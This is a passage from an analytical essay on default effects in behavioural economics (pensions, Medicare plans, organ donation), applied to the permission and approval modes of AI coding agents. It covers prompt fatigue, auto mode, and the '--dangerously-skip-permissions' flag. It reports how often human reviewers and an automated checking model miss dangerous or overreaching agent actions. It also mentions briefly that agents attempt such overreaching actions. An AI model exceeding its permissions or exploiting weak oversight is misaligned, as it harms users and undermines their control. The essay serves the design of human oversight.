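People with the worst-fitting plans lost about three times as much of their medication, but the worst-fitting fifth were only 2.3 percentage points more likely than the best-fitting fifth to choose a plan themselves. This difference did not grow over the next two years, although people with a bad plan learned of the problem whenever a pharmacist told them that a prescription wasn't covered.

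Brot-Goldberg and colleagues calculated how large a friction people would need to have to produce this, using the highest-stakes group and valuing lost medicines at their price. About 3% of people would need to have no friction, 4% a friction worth up to $1,040, and 92% a friction worth more than $1,040. It is hard to see why so few people would fall in the middle, or why most people would find the effort of phoning to return to a familiar plan as bad as losing over $1,000.

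The $1,040 figure depends on how much the lost medicines were worth to the people who went without them. Some will have switched to a cheaper drug that worked as well. If all drugs in a class were perfect substitutes, the loss in the worst-fitting plans would shrink from 12.6% to about 5%, and the weak response would be less surprising. That assumption is extreme, since older and newer antipsychotics, for example, are in the same class.

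#### People who choose only sometimes

A defender of frictions could still argue that people differ greatly in how hard they find choosing. Perhaps a few find it easy and always choose, while most find it so hard that no realistic loss would get them to do it. If that were true, most people should behave the same way each time, and only about 4% should choose on one occasion but not on another.

Brot-Goldberg and colleagues studied 32,852 people whose plan had closed. Medicare assigns everyone in a closing plan to a new one by default, including those who had picked the old plan themselves, so the researchers could compare two decisions by each person. Of the whole group, 26.5% chose actively on one occasion and accepted the default on the other. Only about a quarter of those who had picked their old plan picked the next one. In a statistical model fitted to these patterns, lasting differences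 between people explained about a third of the variation in attention, and changes within the same person over time explained the rest.

These results favour inattention over any fixed burden of choosing as the explanation. They also count against the kind of procrastination that Carroll and colleagues model, in which people leave sooner when staying loses them more. The data don't exclude procrastination by people who always believe they will act tomorrow, because such people could tolerate larger losses. Bouts of exhaustion could also look much like inattention. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues suspect that misunderstanding contributes, because some members may not know that they can change plans or that plans cover different drugs.

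The subjects of the drug-plan studies were older, poorer and often sicker than most employees, and especially than most programmers. Procrastination is a more plausible explanation in the pension studies, which cover people in work. In both sets of studies, people stayed for years with settings they had never chosen.

### Inertia when the default interrupts

Unlike a pension default, a cautious approval default regularly reminds the user that she has a choice. Suppose, for illustration, that each permission prompt has a one in a thousand chance of making her reconsider the approval mode. At fifty prompts a day, there is an even chance that she will have reconsidered it within 14 working days. The Medicare finding that the same person's attention varies over time makes this more plausible, since a user who ignores the setting on Monday may well reconsider it on Thursday. Real prompts won't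 have equal and independent chances, because people get used to them, but there are so many prompts that inattention alone is unlikely to keep a regular user on the default for long.

Prompts also weaken procrastination, because the burden of staying in the current mode is immediate. Suppose switching takes ten minutes, mostly spent reading about what the looser mode allows, and the user answers fifty prompts a day at five seconds each, or 250 seconds in total. If she felt that burden only later, as with a pension, then under the rule for waiting, a β of 0.6 would lead her to put off switching as long as a day's delay added less than 400 seconds. Because she feels it at once, she doesn't discount it, so the limit falls to 240 seconds and she switches today. If she skips the reading and changes mode from the prompt itself, as Claude Code often allows, switching takes only a second or two of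 effort, and nearly any amount of prompting exceeds the limit.

An interruption may not be enough to overcome inertia. A refused prescription is a more unpleasant interruption than a permission prompt, yet it led almost nobody to change plan. One likely reason is that patients don't learn from a refusal that they can change plans. Users learn that they can change modes if a permission prompt includes a looser mode among its answers, but if it offers only yes and no, they might spend months annoyed by a mode they don't know they can leave. Inertia should therefore keep more users in the cautious mode in products where the setting is in a menu.

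Once a user has switched to a looser mode, inertia tends to keep her there. The mode rarely prompts her, so, as with a pension, she has few occasions to reconsider it. In the Medicare data, about 99% of those who let themselves be moved to a new plan were still in it two years later, and employees who join a 401(k) rarely stop contributing. Deleting the wrong folder would certainly get a user's attention, but smaller or less visible harms may not, given how little people responded to losing a tenth of their medication.

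The Medicare reassignments also suggest that when a company changes the starting mode, as Anthropic did for most Claude Code plans in August 2026, most users who were in Manual only because they had never touched the setting will stay in the new mode. Their earlier use of Manual would be little evidence of whether they wanted its protection.

### The occasional user

If prompts break inertia, the cautious default should last longest among people who seldom see them. Suppose someone runs an agent once a month and answers ten prompts each time. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance per prompt, she would need almost six years to reach an even chance of having reconsidered her mode. Her prompts take 50 seconds a session, well under the 240-second limit, so even if she wanted to switch, she would tend to leave it for next time. They take ten minutes a year, as long as switching does, so staying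 isn't clearly a mistake for her either.

The share of people in the cautious mode should fall as use rises. Auto-approval is more common among experienced users, but experience also brings skill and trust in the agent, and either could produce the same pattern. A fairer test would compare people who have used an agent for the same length of time but seen different numbers of approval prompts. Light users also make up a larger share of accounts than of activity, so many users could keep a cautious default even if it covers only a small part of what agents do.

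## Effort costs of switching and of staying

The formula for leaving a default counts two kinds of switching effort: the mechanical steps (*m*) and the thought needed to choose something else (*k*). In Afghanistan, the thought seemed to be the larger obstacle. If mechanical effort keeps people on a default elsewhere, the default should lose most of its effect once leaving it takes almost no mechanical effort.

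### Defaults that are nearly free to leave

In *Partitioning Default Effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues asked people to imagine a home renovation in which a contractor had fitted 18 light bulbs, either incandescent ($9 in total) or efficient fluorescent ($54). The contractor offered to swap them the next day with no charge for labour. In the first experiment, 43.8% of participants chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20.2% when fluorescent bulbs were installed. In the second, the figures were 46.5% and 23.6%. The default shifted choices by about 23 percentage points in both experiments, even though switching required little more than telling the contractor.

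The researchers measured effort but did not vary it, so the effect might have been larger if people had needed to buy and fit the bulbs themselves. Participants rated how much they had chosen an option because it was easier. These ratings did not predict who kept the default in the first experiment. They did in the second, but not after the researchers accounted for what participants had been thinking about.

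Those thoughts predicted choices much better. People tended to list more reasons for the installed bulb, and to list them earlier. In a third experiment, the researchers told participants which reasons to list first. The default moved choices by 39 points when people began with reasons for the installed bulb, and by a statistically insignificant 7 points when they began with reasons for the other one.

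Dinner and colleagues conclude that reversing the order eliminates the default effect, but their figures support a weaker claim, that thinking about the alternative first can offset the effect without removing it. The 39 points combine the effects of the default and the order, and the 7 points are what remains when the two effects oppose each other. If the effects add up, the default alone still accounted for between 16 and 23 points.

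An experiment with real money found a much smaller default effect. For *Who Chooses Annuities?*, Agnew, Anderson and colleagues (2007) recruited 845 adults in Virginia to play a retirement game. Each had $60 to invest or to spend on an annuity, which paid $16.77 for every round the player survived. To create a default, the researchers attached the record sheet for one option to the instructions, and anyone who wanted the other option had to ask for its sheet. People given the annuity sheet were only 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to choose the annuity than people given the investment sheet. A five-minute slide show about the drawbacks of one option moved choices by roughly 10 to 20 points, so people's preferences were not fixed.

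Agnew and colleagues suggest that their default was weak because participants had to choose on the spot, whereas real defaults let people procrastinate. That explanation fits the pension evidence but not the light bulb experiment, where people also had to answer at once. Unlike the light bulb participants, the annuity players had sat through a presentation and read detailed instructions about both options, so they had already done much of the thinking. A free exit may remove most of a default effect only when both *k* and *m* are low. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this, but it is consistent with the Afghanistan results.

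### Time to decide

White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, varied how long people had to choose. Participants earned an extra 10 cents and decided whether to give it to a children's cancer charity. Donating was preselected for half of them, and keeping the money for the rest. Some had two seconds to change the selection, and others had as long as they liked. The table shows how many more people donated when donating was the default.

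| Data | Participants | Two seconds | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 119 | 42 points | −7 points |
| Experiment 3 | 222 | 54 points | 17 points |
| Experiment 4, told about the limit | 314 | 46 points | about 2 points in both groups |
| Experiment 4, not told | 323 | 65 points | about 2 points in both groups |
| All studies pooled, including pilots | 2,359 | 45 points | 10 points |

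Without a time limit, the default effect was statistically significant only in the pooled data. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, the default made almost no difference overall (50% against 48%). It raised donations among people who decided within 1.6 seconds and lowered them among people who took longer than 3.9 seconds.

Participants in the "no limit" condition took only about six seconds on average. The light-bulb experiments found a substantial default effect with much slower decisions, and people who took about 64 seconds kept the default as often as people who took about 23. White and colleagues argue that both light-bulb groups were too slow to reveal an effect of haste. That may be right, but it also means that some defaults still influence people after a minute's thought.

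The two-second limit probably kept some people from clicking in time, as well as cutting short their thinking. Participants had read about the charity and the preselected option on an earlier page, so they could have made up their minds before the clock started. In the third experiment, the limited group took an average of 2.0 seconds with little variation, which suggests that time ran out for many of them with the preselected answer still in place. They did not report feeling less able to make the choice they wanted, which counts against missed clicks as the whole explanation. Still, missed clicks probably account for some of the 45 points. They could also explain why the effect was smaller among people who knew about the limit, since those people could get ready to click. White and colleagues suggest instead that these people noticed the pressure and corrected for it.

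When a developer is in a hurry, these results apply more directly to the preselected answer in an approval prompt, such as "Allow Once" in VS Code, than to the starting mode. Haste may also keep her in a cautious starting mode, because she never stops to compare it with the others, but she would approve most of the actions the mode was meant to make her check.

### The cost of staying

In all these experiments, keeping the default cost nothing further. A staying cost has to enter the model separately, whether it arises from a product's design or from a deliberate attempt to drive people out, as with some banks' overdraft defaults. For a user of a cautious approval default, the condition for leaving becomes:

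n × c > m + k + H

- *n* is the number of prompts she expects to answer if she stays.
- *c* is the cost of each prompt in time and annoyance.
- *H* is the expected harm from less checking if she leaves.

This is the earlier formula with the benefit of leaving written as *n* × *c* − *H*. It omits present bias because the prompts and switching both require effort from her now. It also omits implied endorsement, which would raise her estimate of *H* if she took the cautious setting as a warning.

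In this invented example, a developer answers sixty approval prompts a day at ten seconds each, which takes ten minutes. If switching takes two minutes, including the time to think about it, the developer recovers that time after twelve prompts, or a fifth of a day. If effort were the only consideration, nobody who used the agent daily would keep the default.

Suppose that leaving exposes her to a mistake, such as a deleted database, that would take two eight-hour days, or 960 minutes, to repair. Staying is then worthwhile if leaving would add more than a 10 in 960 chance of the mistake each day, or about one mistake every 96 working days. If the repair took ten days, the threshold would be one mistake every 480 working days. The two-minute switch barely affects either threshold, because she makes it once while the prompts and the risk continue. For a regular user, the choice depends on whether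 the average prompt prevents enough harm to justify the time it takes to answer.

*H* includes only the mistakes she would have caught. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after fifty or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers. The table applies these rates to the two-day mistake, on the assumption that nothing checks the agent's actions after she leaves.

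| Share of dangerous commands she catches | Staying pays if the agent attempts one more often than |
|---|---|
| 100% | every 96 working days |
| 13.6% | every 13 working days |
| 5% | every 5 working days |

The cautious mode is therefore most useful to people who read the prompts. For someone choosing between Manual and auto mode, Manual may be the worse choice, because auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. If those rates held in ordinary use, switching to auto mode would reduce both her effort and her risk. However, an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the checking model missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions taken from real sessions, and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

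A user can also reduce the effort of keeping her current setting by approving prompts unread. At one second each, sixty prompts a day take one minute, so it would take two days to recover the two minutes spent switching. She then has less reason to switch, but the prompts protect her much less. This is one reason Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. It may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, so a product that learns from past clicks could adopt permissions the user never meant to grant.

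Uninformative prompts make this shortcut more tempting, because a proper check takes far longer than ten seconds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The user would have to read the file to judge the request. Such prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 incident reports.

### A way out inside the prompt

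The two-minute estimate for switching is often too high. A Claude Code user who sees "Yes, and don't ask again" has to answer the prompt anyway, and choosing that option takes no more effort than choosing "Yes". It also takes little thought, because the prompt names the command that the new rule will cover. She sees the option just after an interruption, when she is most annoyed, whereas to use a settings menu she would have to remember the annoyance later and look for a fix.

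This usually stops only some of the prompts. A rule for `npm test`, for example, ends the prompts for that command only. Anthropic limits the option to prompts that can show everything the rule would allow, and when a user approves several commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval. But the rules accumulate across sessions, so a user can move most of the way to auto-approve in small steps, each of which saves her some prompts, without ever deciding how much checking she wants overall.

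People may also take the option for relief from prompts, without thinking much about the permission. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. The researchers then tested a prototype whose "Always Allow" applied only within a stated boundary, such as one project folder. Participants chose it 3.5 times as often as others chose a conventional version that gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool. The ratio is rough because the sample was small, but it suggests that an option can make prompts easy to dismiss while granting only limited permission, and that users may even prefer this.

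### Ways to change the balance

A designer who wants more people to keep some form of approval can lower *n* or *c*, or raise *m* and *k*.

If the developer in the example answered six prompts a day instead of sixty, staying would take her one minute a day. She would still make up the two minutes spent switching within two days, so effort alone would not keep her from switching. The harm needed to justify staying would fall tenfold, from one two-day mistake every 96 working days to one every 960, provided the six remaining prompts covered the dangerous actions. Claude Code already runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking. Sandboxes can remove many more prompts, but Wang and colleagues note that they protect the user only when configured correctly. Anthropic adds that each new capability needs further configuration, which moves some of the effort from answering prompts to maintaining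 the sandbox. Users can also write their own standing rules, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a rule telling the agent to ask still leaves every matching action for the user to decide.

Prompting only for risky actions requires something to judge the risk first. Anthropic's checking model does this in two stages, a fast filter and then a slower review of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, the filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. Auto mode blocks flagged actions, but a product could send them to the user instead. If the same rates applied to sixty actions a day, the filter alone would produce about five needless prompts a day, and the full system about one every four days. The filter alone would be somewhat safer, however,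 since it missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and the full system missed 17%.

Rarer prompts might also get more attention, although the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. A rare prompt would probably need to explain why the action looked risky. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no product that limited its prompts in this way. Copilot's Assisted permissions, in which a second model refers doubtful actions to the user, now come close.

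**Approval of a whole plan.** An agent can present its plan and ask for approval once before it starts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command. Reviewing a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstanding, but a plan rarely lists every command, so approving it can't replace checks on individual actions. Plan approval can also let users skip those checks, because when auto mode is available, the first approval option that Anthropic lists for a plan in Claude Code also switches the session to auto mode.

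Claude Code users can reach auto mode with a keyboard shortcut and no confirmation. Bypassing permissions altogether is harder, because they must first enable the mode, for example by starting the program with a flag called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. The name works as a warning, but typing it takes trivial effort compared with continuing to answer prompts. Ten minutes of prompts a day adds up to nearly 37 hours over 220 working days, so a switch would have to take that long to outweigh a year of prompts. Procrastination could stop some people from making a shorter switch. With a β of 0.6, the developer would keep putting off any switch that took more than 25 minutes. Few companies would build a setting that took that long to change, and a shorter delay would mostly deter people who see few prompts.

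Making switching harder also penalises users who have good reason to switch. Someone who runs an agent in a disposable container, with nothing valuable inside and no network access, has an *H* close to zero. Prompts give her almost no protection, yet she faces the same obstacle as someone working on a live customer database. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between types of task explained only 2.1%. An obstacle designed for the average developer would therefore suit few of them. Developers kept on prompts against their wishes could still approve every request without reading it. Where effort causes a default effect, Dinner and colleagues instead recommend making switching easier and setting the default to whatever people would choose without one.

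That advice assumes that users bear the consequences of their choices and can judge them. A developer who deletes a customer database harms other people, and she may have no idea how likely that mistake is. This is a reason to make her stop and think before she leaves the cautious mode, but not to add steps that teach her nothing. A tool can also require approval for a dangerous action instead of making the mode harder to leave. Even when a user bypasses permissions, Claude Code prompts her before running a command to delete her entire home folder, so leaving the cautious mode can be easy without removing the prompt before one of the worst mistakes.

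## Defaults read as recommendations

Reminders and effort both tend to push a regular user to switch away from a cautious approval default, so if she keeps it, the most likely reason is that she reads it as a recommendation.

People may read a default as a recommendation if they assume that someone chose it for them, knows more about the matter than they do, and wants it to go well for them. They can then conclude that the preset option is probably right for them, and keep it unless they know something the chooser doesn't. This reasoning is sensible, and Madrian and Shea suspected that employees applied it to their default fund. But an employee may not share all three assumptions. She may not realise that anyone chose the 3% contribution rate, or she may doubt that anybody in human resources understands investing. If she suspects that her employer picked the fund to save itself money, she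 might avoid it.

### Whether a default reveals an opinion

A default works as advice only if people who favour an option tend to make it the default, and people who meet the default infer that preference. *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. It concludes that default effects arise partly because policymakers reveal their attitudes when they choose a default. Participants answered questions about imagined situations with no money at stake, so the experiments are better evidence that people can draw the inference than that they act on it.

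Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2017), in *Choice architecture 2.0*, describe a field study in which about a third of the employees who had stayed with a default retirement plan said they believed it was the recommended one. That figure is rough, because someone who never opened the form may give a reasonable-sounding explanation for staying when a researcher asks.

An employer can also give advice by accident through the options it offers. In an early programme, Save More Tomorrow, employees who had turned down immediate enrolment could commit to saving more after future pay rises, and saving went up. A later study offered employees a direct choice between saving now and saving later, and total contributions fell. Krijnen and colleagues think employees read this choice as a sign that their employer didn't consider saving urgent. A follow-up laboratory experiment supported this explanation.

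People also infer more from some defaults than from others. In *A Reasons-based Framework for Understanding Default Effects*, Tannenbaum observes that automatic enrolment sways employees more than non-enrolment does, and attributes the difference to the information each conveys. An employer that enrols everybody has plainly made a decision, while one that enrols nobody may never have considered the question.

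### Telling people that the default is random

*Default as advice?* (2021) reports an online experiment by the Dutch financial regulator AFM that followed the same logic as the Afghan savings trial. The 1,076 respondents said whether their pension fund should change a policy, for example by investing more sustainably. With nothing preselected, 47% chose the change. That share rose to 70% when the form preselected the change and fell to 24% when it preselected the current policy.

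Other respondents saw the same forms with a note that the preselected option had been chosen at random. The figures were then 64% and 28%. The gap between the two forms shrank from 46 points to 36, so implied advice would account for about a fifth of the original gap. This estimate is uncertain because neither of the two reductions was statistically significant. Some respondents may also have skipped or disbelieved the note, which would hide part of the effect of advice. The pension choices were also hypothetical.

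Krijnen and colleagues describe a study of charitable giving with a similar result. A low reference amount reduced donations, and the reduction was larger when the charity presented the amount as a suggestion than when people learned that it was random.

Both results fit the Afghan trial, where a default assigned by lottery still had a 40-point effect. None of these experiments shows how much endorsement would add if following the advice were a daily burden.

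### Varying what the setter knows and wants

Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2013), in *Incentives and Information as Driving Forces of Default Effects*, tested the reasoning by having 288 people, mostly students in Bonn, play a guessing game for real money. Each person kept the same role for all 50 rounds. In each round the computer drew nine cards, each equally likely to be red or black, and a "decider" earned 50 points for saying correctly which colour was more common. A "setter" received a hint that was right 80% of the time, then preset one colour as the default. The decider could accept it or opt out and choose for herself.

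The decider also saw either two or five of the cards. Sometimes she learned nothing from them, as when she saw one of each colour. At other times they made her right 69%, 77%, 94% or 100% of the time. She was therefore sometimes worse informed than the setter and sometimes better.

What varied between groups was how the setters earned their points.

| When the setter earned points | Defaults that matched the setter's hint | Defaults accepted |
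|---|---|---|
| When the decider was right | 98% | 90% |
| Half the setters as above, half as below | 75% | 74% |
| When the decider chose red | 56% | 58% |

Deciders accepted defaults more readily from setters who shared their interests. The lowest rate, 58%, overstates deciders' trust, since a decider who ignored the default would still agree with it about half the time.

When the default contradicted the decider's own cards, deciders with better information than the setter nearly always opted out, whatever the setter's motive. Those with weaker information often deferred to a setter on their side, and less often to one who wasn't. People therefore seem to weigh both the setter's knowledge and goodwill.

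However, deciders did not discount enough for setters' selfish motives. When setters earned points only for red, deciders whose own information was weaker should have ignored the default, but they followed it against their own cards about 20% of the time. In the mixed group they did so 40–50% of the time, compared with a predicted 20–30%. Deciders whose information was nearly as good as the setter's lost the most, and would have earned more by trusting their own cards.

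In the mixed group, a setter who profited only from red had no motive to preset black, so a black default came from an honest setter and was right 80% of the time. A red default could have come from either kind of setter, and it was right only 60% of the time if selfish setters always preset red. These odds imply that a decider whose own cards were right 69% of the time should have followed a black default and ignored a red one. In general, a default is better evidence of the setter's honest opinion when it goes against the setter's interest.

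*Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, 2025) found that people were more likely to follow a default than to accept advice containing the same information. People must therefore follow defaults partly for reasons other than what they learn from them. A representative survey in the same paper found that consumers commonly think companies set defaults strategically, so the suspicion that deciders showed in the laboratory is also common outside it.

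### Distrusted and trusted setters

People usually have to guess why someone set a default. McKenzie, Liersch and Sher's *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* reports that default effects shrink when people distrust whoever set the default, and suggests that they might even reverse. Krijnen and colleagues list several laboratory and field studies, including one by Tannenbaum and Ditto, in which defaults from distrusted setters failed or backfired. They give the example of a customer who removes an expensive upgrade because she thinks the seller preselected it to make her spend more. She rejects it because she thinks it is a bad deal, not to defy the seller, so she is still judging its quality.

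A user who trusts an agent's maker may accept the agent's default settings without working out what the maker knows. In *The Effects of Organizational Trust on Investors' Expectations and Allocations*, Agnew, Gropper and colleagues (2026) attached the names of different organisations to otherwise identical index funds. People expected higher returns and less risk of loss from a fund with a trusted name. They also put 5 to 13 percentage points more of their money into it than those beliefs could explain. The experiment involved no defaults, so it is only indirect evidence about agent settings.

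### Advice, custom and possession

Two other causes of default effects are easy to confuse with endorsement. One is a *social norm*, a belief about what most people do or ought to do, whereas endorsement concerns only the opinion of whoever set the default. The other is *endowment*, the tendency to prefer what one already has, which Jachimowicz and colleagues also linked to larger default effects. Endowment can lead a person to keep a setting even if she thinks nobody recommended it.

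A default can change what a choice means to people, as well as what they think the person who set it wants. Krijnen and colleagues describe an experiment by Davidai, Gilovich and Ross (2012) in which Americans read about a country with either an opt-in or an opt-out rule for organ donation. Those who read about the opt-in rule rated donating as a sacrifice comparable to leaving one's wealth to charity, while those who read about the opt-out rule rated it closer to letting someone go ahead in a queue. The rule changed their idea of what an ordinary person does and what counts as exceptional, and it could do this even if they didn't believe the government was giving good advice.

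The same could happen with approval modes. If Manual is the default, a developer who turns on auto-approve may feel she is taking a risk, and she would have to explain herself if something went wrong. She may feel that choosing Manual is fussy if auto mode is the default. These feelings probably matter more to someone whose colleagues can see her settings.

A change of default helps separate endorsement from endowment. When a company changes its default mode, people who follow its advice should switch to the new mode, while people attached to what they have should want to keep the old one. Assigning modes by lottery also separates the two effects, because a random assignment carries no recommendation and leaves only attachment. New users are useful too, because they haven't had time to become attached to a mode.

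### A cautious default as advice

A maker that sets its agent to ask before most actions suggests that the agent needs supervision. A new user has good reason to take that suggestion seriously, because the maker has seen the agent work for many people and she may not have seen it work at all. Krijnen and colleagues expect people who are unsure what they want to look for guidance in how options are presented. In the Dutch experiment, preselection had an effect 22 percentage points larger on people who scored low on a short financial knowledge test than on people who answered every question correctly.

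Endorsement can keep a user in the cautious mode by raising *H*, the harm she expects from less checking. The developer who spends ten minutes a day on prompts and fears a two-day mistake saves time by staying only if the mode prevents more than one such mistake every 96 working days. If she expects it to prevent one every 200 days, she should leave, but if the default persuades her that the true figure is one every 50, she should stay. If the default raises her estimate but not past one every 96 days, she should still leave.

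An agent's maker knows how often the agent makes mistakes but not what a particular user stands to lose, so that user can reasonably treat a default meant for everyone as poor advice about her own project.

A company that sells an agent probably earns more when the agent runs longer with fewer interruptions. A cautious default goes against that interest, so by the logic of the card game, users should find it fairly convincing as a recommendation. They have more reason to discount a permissive default, which suits the company. But a company whose agent deletes customers' files will lose customers, so concern for its reputation brings its interests closer to the user's.

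#### What weakens the advice

Users also infer what the maker recommends from sources other than the default. If its advertisements show an agent working unattended for hours, a user who has to approve every file edit may conclude that the company doesn't believe in its own setting. A "recommended" label on another mode contradicts the default directly. Users may not follow the label, since people have been found to follow defaults more readily than equally informative advice, but that finding doesn't settle what they do when a default and a label favour different modes.

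The approval prompt can also undermine the default. When Claude Code users see the option "yes, and switch to auto mode", they can reasonably infer that Anthropic thinks the switch is acceptable for someone in their position. This is the Save More Tomorrow problem again, because Anthropic offers users a way to stop checking actions just as it asks them to check one.

People are more likely to notice a default when it changes. Krijnen and colleagues expect people to ask why a setting exists mainly when they notice that it has changed, and to stop asking once the new one feels normal. While Manual was the default, users could take it for ordinary software caution that nobody had thought much about. The move to auto mode in August 2026 was clearly a decision, and it removed much of the reason to treat Manual as the maker's advice. Anyone who stayed in Manual afterwards must have had another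 reason or not known about the change.

Experience also weakens the advice, but more slowly if the user took it as a warning about rare harm rather than frequent harm. Suppose a new user thinks it equally likely that the agent attempts something seriously harmful once in 100 actions or once in 10,000. After 300 harmless actions, about six days at fifty prompts a day, she should put the chance of the higher rate at only 5%. If the higher rate were instead once in 1,000 actions, the same record should leave her at 43%, and she would need roughly 3,300 harmless actions, or 65 working days, to reach 5%. Many users probably relax sooner than these figures justify, and someone who approves requests without reading them may count harmful actions as harmless.

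The word "dangerously" in the flag for Claude Code's bypass mode explicitly warns against an alternative, rather than implicitly recommending the default. The warning covers only that mode, and a user who heeds it can still switch to auto mode, so it may affect which mode people switch to more than whether they leave the default.

### Prompts as legal cover

Users might think the company shows permission prompts so that it can blame them when something goes wrong, rather than to give advice. Careful and careless users alike would then treat the prompt as a formality and learn nothing from it about how dangerous the agent is. In the terms of the card game, the company would set the same default whatever it knew, so the default would carry no information.

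Even a default that requires approval purely to protect the company legally is some evidence of danger. Approval prompts annoy customers, so a company would use them for legal protection only if it thought harm, or at least a lawsuit, was reasonably likely. But such a default is weaker evidence than a safety team's considered judgement, and a user who sees it only as self-protection could easily dismiss it.

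The survey figures fit both readings. Many developers skim requests or approve them by default. They may see the prompts as a formality, or they may have once taken the prompts as good advice and since grown tired.

An experiment could test whether users read the default as a recommendation by varying what new users learn about why they start in Manual. One group would get no explanation, as usual. A second would read the engineers' actual reasons for thinking that the agent needs supervision. The company would choose the starting mode of each user in a third group by lottery, tell them so, and compare only those who drew Manual with the other groups. A fourth group would read that the prompts record who approved each action, provided that this was true. The company would count how many users in each group were still in Manual after a month.

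The group given no explanation would help show how users ordinarily interpret the default. If users read it as advice, this group should stay on Manual about as long as those who read the engineers' reasons, and longer than those who drew Manual in the lottery. If users see it as legal cover, this group should leave about as fast as those who read about the record of approvals, and not much later than the lottery group. Plain indifference would produce similar departures, so a short survey asking users what the prompts are for would help to distinguish the two.

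If 60% of the lottery group stayed in Manual, the company would need about 350 users per group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 1,500 to detect 5 points. The Dutch experiment divided its 1,076 respondents among several versions of the form, which may be why it could not confirm differences of 4 to 6 points. Recording how often each group refuses a bad request would also help, since a user who stays in Manual because she believes the advice is likely to read the prompts more carefully than one who never got round to changing the setting.

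## Organ donation and the gap between setting and outcome

A company that counts how many users stay in Manual is assuming that people in that mode check what the agent does. Governments made a similar assumption about organ donation. Under an opt-out law, the state presumes that people consent to donation unless they object. Switching from an opt-in law to an opt-out one puts far more people on record as donors but has not reliably produced more transplants.

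### What the default does to recorded consent

Much of the interest in opt-out laws goes back to a 2003 study by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. Some participants read that residents were not donors by default, and others that residents were. Both groups could keep or change that status with one click, while a third group had to choose with no default. Under opt-in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% with no default. One click takes too little effort to explain much of the 40-point gap. The similar rates under opt-out and no default suggest that most participants favoured donation and that the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing to it.

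Johnson and Goldstein then found in European records that consent rates ranged from 4% to 28% in opt-in countries and from 86% to almost 100% in opt-out countries. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) puts the averages at about 15% and 98%. The Netherlands, then an opt-in country, had sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, with no effect on its consent rate.

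However, the two averages measure different things. The opt-in figure covers people who signed up, and the opt-out figure covers everyone who has not objected, including people who have never heard of the law. Suppose in both kinds of country 10% of people would sign up as donors if asked to opt in, 2% would register an objection if asked to opt out, and the rest would do nothing. The consent rates would then be 10% and 98%, although the two populations felt and behaved identically.

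The difference in actual donations was much smaller. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out countries had 16.4 deceased donors per million people a year between 1991 and 2001, compared with 14.1 in opt-in countries.

Part of the online result also did not appear when people made real decisions. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, linked their experiment to the Massachusetts donor registry, so 1,043 residents could change their actual status. Some saw a box to tick if they wanted to join, the format that had produced 42% in the imagined choice. Others had to answer yes or no, which had produced 79%. Among the 377 people who were not yet donors, registrations were 2 to 4 percentage points lower when an answer was required, a difference well within chance.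 The sample was too small to reliably detect a difference below about 14 points, but the pooled effect in records from three states that had changed their question was also close to zero.

Kessler and Roth could not test an opt-out default, because US law requires donors to say yes. Their result therefore casts doubt on the difference between opt-in and no default, but not on the effect of opt-out on how many people are recorded as donors. They also found that 27% of the unregistered participants, all of whom had passed up an earlier chance to register, did so when asked again.

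A default can also affect an early step but have little effect on the next one. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2019) describes an experiment in which 4,005 British adults could visit the official registration site. Visits were 53% higher when the box for visiting was already ticked, but fewer than 1% of all participants completed a registration.

### What happened to donations after a switch

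Steffel and colleagues reviewed the research up to 2019 and concluded that donation and transplant rates are higher under opt-out laws, though the law is one factor among many. Most of the cross-country studies with statistical controls found 13% to 43% more deceased donors under these laws. Such comparisons can't fully separate the law's effect from that of other policies and practices. Spain passed its opt-out law in 1979, but Dallacker and colleagues point out that donations began to rise only ten years later, after changes such as a national network of transplant coordinators. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* describes the legal frameworks in Spain and England as similar, yet Spain had 46.7 donors per million people in 2022, far more than England.

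Following one country over time avoids comparing Spain with England, but donations may rise over time for reasons unrelated to the law. Dallacker and colleagues tracked donations in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, all of which switched to opt-out, and found that the odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law. At that rate, the odds rise by about 30% in a decade, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show a large gain even if the law had no effect. After they allowed for the trend, the switch was associated with a 1.7% fall in the odds of donation, with a plausible range from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. They also found no sign that donations grew faster in later years. Only five of the 39 opt-out countries they identified had usable data, so a law might still have worked elsewhere.

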